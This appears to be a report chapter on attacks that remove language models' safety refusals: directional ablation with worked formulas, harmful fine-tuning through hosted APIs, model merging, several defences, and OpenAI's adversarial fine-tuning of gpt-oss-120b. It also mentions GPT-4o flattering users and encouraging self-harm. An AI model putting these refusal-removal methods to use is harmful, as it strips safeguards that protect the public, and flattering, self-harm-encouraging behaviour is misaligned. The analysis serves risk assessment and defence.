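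Their defence shows more clearly why a host might have an advantage. They insert a fixed component after the model's last layer that blocks the gradient from harmful examples, so those examples barely change the weights before it. In six combinations of model and dataset, attack success after fine-tuning stayed close to its original level. The tests assume an attacker who has about 100 harmful examples and cannot remove or bypass the component. That restriction is realistic for a hosted customer, who has no access to the component, but it is a strong assumption about someone who holds all the weights.

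A host can also intervene during training, which may help more than choosing safe hyperparameters. In 2023, mixing safe examples into the harmful data greatly reduced the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although that model had no special defence.

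## Removing refusal by editing weights directly

Directional ablation, which defeated SEAM on two of three tests in the previous section, requires reading the model's internal activations and changing its weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this edit removes refusals from a wide range of open models. Directional ablation is the clearest example of an attack that needs a copy of the weights, although a customer using a hosted fine-tuning API may be able to get a similar model by training.

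### How the edit works

For each token it processes, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The numbers at a given point are called activations. The list has 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-14B, so each set of activations is a vector in 5,120-dimensional space.

Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

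v = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Dividing v by its length gives the refusal direction r, which has length 1. For any activation x, rᵀx is the component of x along r. If the model refuses when this component is high, keeping it at zero should stop the refusals.

Each layer adds to the residual stream through weight matrices. The edit replaces every such matrix W with

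W' = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and rrᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies along r. The edited matrix therefore gives the old output minus its part along r.

Take a case with two dimensions and r = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the original matrix gives the output (1, 2). Its component along r is

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

so the part to remove is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The component of this new output along r is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.

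The edit removes only one of 5,120 dimensions, which helps explain how a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its ability. With only two dimensions, the same edit would be drastic, because every output would fall on a single line.

The change to each matrix W is −r(rᵀW), which has rank 1, so even a rank-1 LoRA update to that matrix could represent it. But a customer using a hosted fine-tuning API cannot calculate this change or write it directly into the weights.

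An attacker who controls the running model can also subtract the refusal component from its activations without editing the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes this as mathematically identical to editing the weights, but as a different threat. Edited weights can be saved and passed on, whereas the run-time subtraction lasts only while someone applies it.

### Refusal and general ability after the edit

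Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction whose removal suppressed refusals. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests, which is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal. On Llama-3-8B, the edit reduced the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost under $5, about what Volkov later spent removing refusals from a model of that size with LoRA.

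The edit had little effect on most tests of general ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) removed the same kind of direction from seven models, and the models' TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 points. For example, Llama-3-8B went from 52.8 to 48.7 and Gemma-2-9B from 61.1 to 52.8. When the researchers searched for a direction by gradient descent instead of taking a difference of averages, the loss was about 40% smaller. They also found that for many models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most of the directions obtained from averages did too much damage to be useful.

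Removing refusals does not make a model more skilled. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a study of security tasks in which the edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for this family of edits.)

### One direction or several

Later work disputes the claim that a single direction accounts for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in all the models they tested. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions that uses no negative coefficients, and removing any direction in it should reduce refusals. However, the directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

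Several directions could still reflect one mechanism, because even when two were at right angles, removing one weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that barely affected each other anywhere in the network, and found several that each suppressed some refusals. In Gemma-2-2B, removing at least four of these together worked better than removing the original direction. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also finds multiple directions, but treats them as closely related parts of one curved region.

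In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied how models refuse not only harmful requests but also requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as human. They calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed considerably, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction changed the style of refusal, for instance from a moral objection to a statement that the task was impossible.

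Removing directions gave less uniform results. In 27 of the 33 combinations of model and category-specific direction, removal reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test. Removing a single direction calculated across all 11 categories reversed 87.1% on Qwen-7B, 69.5% on Llama-3-8B and 81.1% on Gemma-2-9B. An attacker can therefore reverse most of these models' refusals by removing one well-chosen direction, even if refusal has a complicated internal structure.

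Refusing a request is also separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a different direction for each and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

### Newer models

The developer of one automated tool for these edits reported that removing directions increasingly fails on recent models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer open models, including Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B. He gave each method a nominal search budget of 100 trials and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited model still refused.

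After direction-based edits, the refusal rate of the newer model in each pair ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. Young also tried a newer method that adjusts each chosen matrix so that its outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones, without looking for a direction. With this method, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 26 points below the older model's to 34 points above it.

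Only the increase for direction-based edits on the OLMo pair clearly exceeded the variation between runs. The increase for Gemma came from a set of prompts about malicious code, and the result reversed on public test sets. The study is therefore weak evidence that newer models are generally harder to edit. It also measures the refusal left after a fixed search, and an attacker with the weights can keep searching.

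### Defences against the edit

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models on longer refusals to spread refusal out, making it harder to remove. After the edit, these models still refused over 90% of the time, while refusal in ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.5–1.3%. The edit also made the defended models less coherent, and so less useful to an attacker.

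Other defences interfere with the attacker's estimate of r. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) builds a false signal into the weights, so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. Young reports that this cut the success of an automated attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the later layers to read them. Refusal after the attacker's edit rose by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 on Gemma-2-9B, and Gemma lost more ability than Llama.

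Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the estimate relies on. They measure how well the direction separates harmful from harmless requests in a given layer:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁ + s₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components along r for the two kinds of request, and s₁ and s₂ are their variances. With averages of 5 and 1 and variances of 2 each, d is 16/4 = 4. If training brings the averages to 3.5 and 2.5 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.25, and the difference between the averages is much less informative about how the model tells the requests apart. The training also penalises any change in what the model refuses or answers, because training could otherwise reduce d by destroying refusal. Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including their own, on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP had the best average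 on a score that combines resistance to attack with answer quality.

That comparison covered four weight edits and prefilling but no harmful fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights can switch methods, so a defence against one method may not stop them. Young reports that ReFAT reduced the success of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, but in *TamperBench* fine-tuning defeated the ReFAT model, among others. Defences against the edit also do little for the host of a closed model unless someone steals the weights, because its customers cannot edit them directly.

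### What the edit requires, and what training can do instead

The attacker must be able to read activations on prompts of their choice and write chosen values into the weights. The hosted fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google allow neither. A customer gets losses, sampled answers and a finished model to query, and can change the weights only through the host's own training procedure. Tinker's four main calls don't allow either operation, but its customers can download the open models and edit them elsewhere.

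Hosts have good reasons to withhold both activations and direct write access to the weights. Activations would reveal a great deal about a closed model. Write access would let a customer change the model without submitting any training data for the host to screen, so the host would have to rely on tests of the finished model.

An attacker can remove refusals without access to the weights, because fine-tuning can achieve a similar outcome to editing them directly. Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA, and its refusal score fell to 0.00, compared with 0.01 for the edit. They had the model's weights, but Qi and colleagues had already achieved a similar outcome in 2023 by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through a hosted job. In Russinovich and colleagues' tests on open models, training on a single prompt was more effective on average than either of two direct edits.

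The edited and trained models may also differ in how they judge harm. Training on that one prompt made Gemma-3-12B rate harmful requests as less harmful, whereas removing a refusal direction might leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact. This difference matters little to someone who only wants answers. For that person, the main advantage of holding the weights is avoiding the host's data screening and model tests.

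### What only a holder of the weights can do

Merging is another method that requires the weights. In its simplest form, it averages two models of the same design, weight by weight:

w = (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂

With t = 0.5, weights of 0.50 and 0.70 become 0.60. People merge models that started from the same original to combine their skills. An attacker could merge a model that no longer refuses with a version someone else trained for programming, and might get both properties without further training. A customer of a hosted API can't combine the weights, but could try to imitate the result by training on the second model's answers.

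Training cannot substitute for control over how the model runs. Someone with a private copy can leave out the host's filters and monitoring, and no company limits how many requests they send or how many altered versions they try. A host would probably notice Kuo and colleagues' 96 edits per request, while a private user would need only computing time to make them.

| Act | What it takes | What a hosted customer can do instead |
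|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | Reading activations and writing weights | Often reach similar behaviour by training |
| Merging | Both models' weights | Train on the other model's answers |
| Removing outside filters | Control of the system that serves the model | Only what the host permits |
| Running unobserved | A private or rented machine | Nothing equivalent |
| Keeping a permanent copy | The weight files | Nothing equivalent |

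Someone who has the weights can also share the edited model. Young notes that many edited models are already available on Hugging Face, a site where people publish model weights, so users can get one without knowing how to make the edit. Deleting a model from the site does not affect the copies people already have.

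## gpt-oss: OpenAI fine-tunes its own open model for harm

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they removed nearly all of its refusals but were much less successful at raising its abilities. Fine-tuning through hosted APIs had already removed refusals from closed models in 2023, so one might expect access to the weights to matter most for raising ability.

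### The attacker OpenAI simulated

OpenAI itself tried to make the most harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b and tested them, because how often a released model refuses unsafe prompts reveals little about the versions other people can make from it. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported that refusal rate. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

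Skill probably limits this attacker more than money does. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the run would cost about $4.2 million.

The researchers trained three versions of the model using reinforcement learning and the software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They rewarded the first version for complying with unsafe prompts. They then trained a biology version on a mix of public and internal data, and taught it to use a web browser while answering. The cybersecurity version had a command line and a browser, and trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

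OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking o3.

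### Biology

The fine-tuned model did well on written questions but could not match experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Lower | One point higher |
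| Faults in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Faults in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

These figures come from a near-final version of the model. In the model card, which covers the released version, o3 scored highest on the multiple-choice test too, so the one-point lead means little.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that also had a browser. After a broader assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

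The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model tested, but on most tests its lead was small or within the margin of error. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models for harm or given them all the same tools. An attacker who did both would presumably raise their scores and reduce the lead further. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological risk from open models.

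### Cybersecurity

The original gpt-oss never refused during the cybersecurity tests, so any improvement had to come from greater ability. The score on professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training data rose slightly, but within the margin of error. The cybersecurity version of the released model scored three points below o3. In OpenAI's tests, none of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without help.

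Browsing helped little. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. The model had received extensive training in general skills of this kind before the experiment, which may be why further training on hacking challenges helped so little.

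The researchers also tried supervised training on solutions from a stronger model, and a setup in which gpt-oss chose among several possible next steps. Neither improved results by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more, and the researchers estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when looking for flaws in public code on a private machine, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

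### Removing refusals and raising ability

OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. Versions trained only to stop refusing could give information on every stage those questions covered. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from knowledge the model already had.

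| | Removing refusals | Raising ability |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers rewarded | Compliance with unsafe prompts | Success at tasks in the field, using tools |
| Result in biology | Refusals fell to almost zero | Some improvement, much of it from browsing |
| Result in cybersecurity | No refusals to remove | Slight improvement, within the margin of error |
| What it requires | A few examples or a simple grader | Specialist data, tools, expertise and control of the training loop |
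| Hosted jobs | Achieved in 2023 | Harder, because the host runs the training loop |

Tinker is an exception because it offers gpt-oss-120b and lets customers write their own training loop. A customer's program could probably run a browser or command line between the model's answers and then reward the outcome. An attacker could therefore attempt something like OpenAI's experiment without owning the hardware, but only with LoRA updates, and Thinking Machines would see the data passing through its service.

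OpenAI's results do not show that ability is hard to raise in every model. Because gpt-oss-120b had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, it may have had less to gain than a model with only basic training. But the experiment suggests that an attacker may gain more by starting with a stronger model than by giving a weaker one specialised training.

### What the researchers and outside reviewers questioned

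Several limitations could have led OpenAI to underestimate the worst case. The tools were simple, and the training data was small and left out some skills, including finding previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also did no further pretraining, which might have restored some of the biology material it had filtered out.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove one reference to a confidential draft. METR removed it and said its conclusions had not changed.

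METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR counted eight. Across all reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

The most serious disagreement was about what counts as High. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which made that test especially important to the verdict. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and reran the models. METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from OpenAI's threshold.

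OpenAI acknowledges another weakness in comparing a new model only with existing ones. If five releases in a row each raise a dangerous ability by three points, no single increase looks large, but together they add 15 points. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit.

### Which models an attacker can train

If most of the dangerous ability comes with the original model, what an attacker can do depends heavily on which models they can get. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For example, Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

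The table combines Epoch's scores with the training access available in late 2026.

| Model | Released | Epoch score | Who can fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | April 2025 | 137.6 | Existing OpenAI and Microsoft customers |
| o4-mini (closed) | April 2025 | 146.9 | Existing Microsoft customers |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Selected Microsoft customers |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | May 2026 | 156.3 | Customers of Google's enterprise platform |
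| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 140.8 | Anyone with suitable hardware or a host |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | April 2026 | 151.6 | Anyone with suitable hardware or a host |

OpenAI's remaining customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1, which was almost 20 months old by December 2026 and scored 14 points below the open model Kimi K2.6. Someone who wants a capable model without refusals would do better with Kimi K2.6.

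Google, by contrast, opened reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash in public preview within six weeks of the model's release, much less than the four months by which open models trailed. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only about two points below GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model that spring. An attacker who got past Google's checks could therefore have had a stronger model than any open one, though the uncertainty ranges for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 overlap. The studies in which harmful fine-tunes passed Google's checks date from 2025, before this model existed, so they do not show how well the current checks work.

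Open models have also improved since gpt-oss. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scores about four points above o3, the model OpenAI used as its benchmark for gpt-oss, though the uncertainty ranges overlap here too. OpenAI concluded that a malicious version of gpt-oss would remain below o3, but that conclusion doesn't cover what someone could make from newer open models.

Open models lag somewhat further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open models in the summer of 2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

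The longer attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed to finish any of OpenAI's simulated networks, even after specialised training. The two sets of tests differ and AISI counted partial progress, so the results are not directly comparable. The results are consistent with the view that an attacker gains more from a newer model than from fine-tuning an old one.

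Refusals also did little to prevent misuse of these models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, but it complied after a few more attempts. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. An attacker who uses such a model for hacking may not need to train away its refusals.

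Later estimates of the lag vary with the measure and the models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models on general scores and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap for Chinese models, many of them open, could grow to nine months. It cites tighter controls on access to chips and stronger defences against companies that train their models on a rival's answers.

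### Are tunable closed models as risky as open ones?

Stanford HAI argued in its brief on the 2023 attacks that fine-tuning APIs bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones. It advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, similarly argues that restricting open weights does not address the underlying problem, because fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards. He expects restrictions to drive some users towards foreign providers and unofficial tools that nobody monitors. His argument shows that open and closed models share a weakness, but not that they are equally risky.

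The 2023 attacks support both of them on removing refusals, but the host has other defences, which need separate tests.

Screening has a mixed record, and even the best auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested missed many attacks. But a hosted customer can lose their account over a failed attempt, while someone training an open model privately can keep trying.

How well monitoring works depends more on what the attacker wants. A long hacking campaign needs many requests, which give the host many chances to notice it. Someone who wants a few detailed answers about biology may get them before anyone reviews the account. Outsiders have little evidence of how often monitoring works.

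The host's strongest advantage is that it can withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It can also end hosted fine-tuning altogether, as it is now doing.

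Gomes suggests that the decisive weakness may be that people can alter and run models where nobody can verify what they are doing. Hosted customers cannot do this, so this part of his argument is a reason to treat the two kinds of access differently. He proposes building oversight into the hardware, for example by logging training runs and capping the computing power available to unverified ones. A cap would do little to prevent the removal of refusals, which takes very little computing power. To catch it, logging would have to cover small jobs on ordinary hardware, including chips that people already own.

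The evidence does not support treating a tunable closed model as being as risky as an open model of the same ability, because the host can limit how widely and for how long people misuse the closed one, even if it often fails to stop the first attempt. But if a host offers fine-tuning of a much stronger model than any open one and its checks fail, the closed model could be more dangerous until the host notices the attack.

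### What developers do before an open release

Casper and colleagues wrote in an August 2026 review that safety work on open models was still at an early stage, and that gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines also reports such tests for Inkling. The technical reports for most leading open models mention no such tests, and the field has no standard procedure for them.

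Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has given mixed results. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss. It then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had this reduction, and the two did about equally well on biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports much stronger protection from a more thorough filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work when it removes a whole scientific field, but that its success may depend on how developers carry it out. They see less promise in filtering as a way to preserve refusals.

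It is also unclear how much resistance would matter in practice. Even if a model withstands thousands of updates, an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars. A shortage of suitable training data might be a greater obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider that an open question. OpenAI's experiment provides some evidence, since even a well-equipped team with specialist data did not bring gpt-oss to expert level at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

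Developers can also release a model in stages. They can keep some of its layers on their own servers and let users run the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. They can instead encrypt the model so that users need the developer's help to run it, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

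A developer could also offer a hosted fine-tuning API before releasing the weights and watch what customers do with the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this would usually leave the training data unrestricted, so that customers behave as they would after the release. If the results were alarming, the developer could still withhold the weights.
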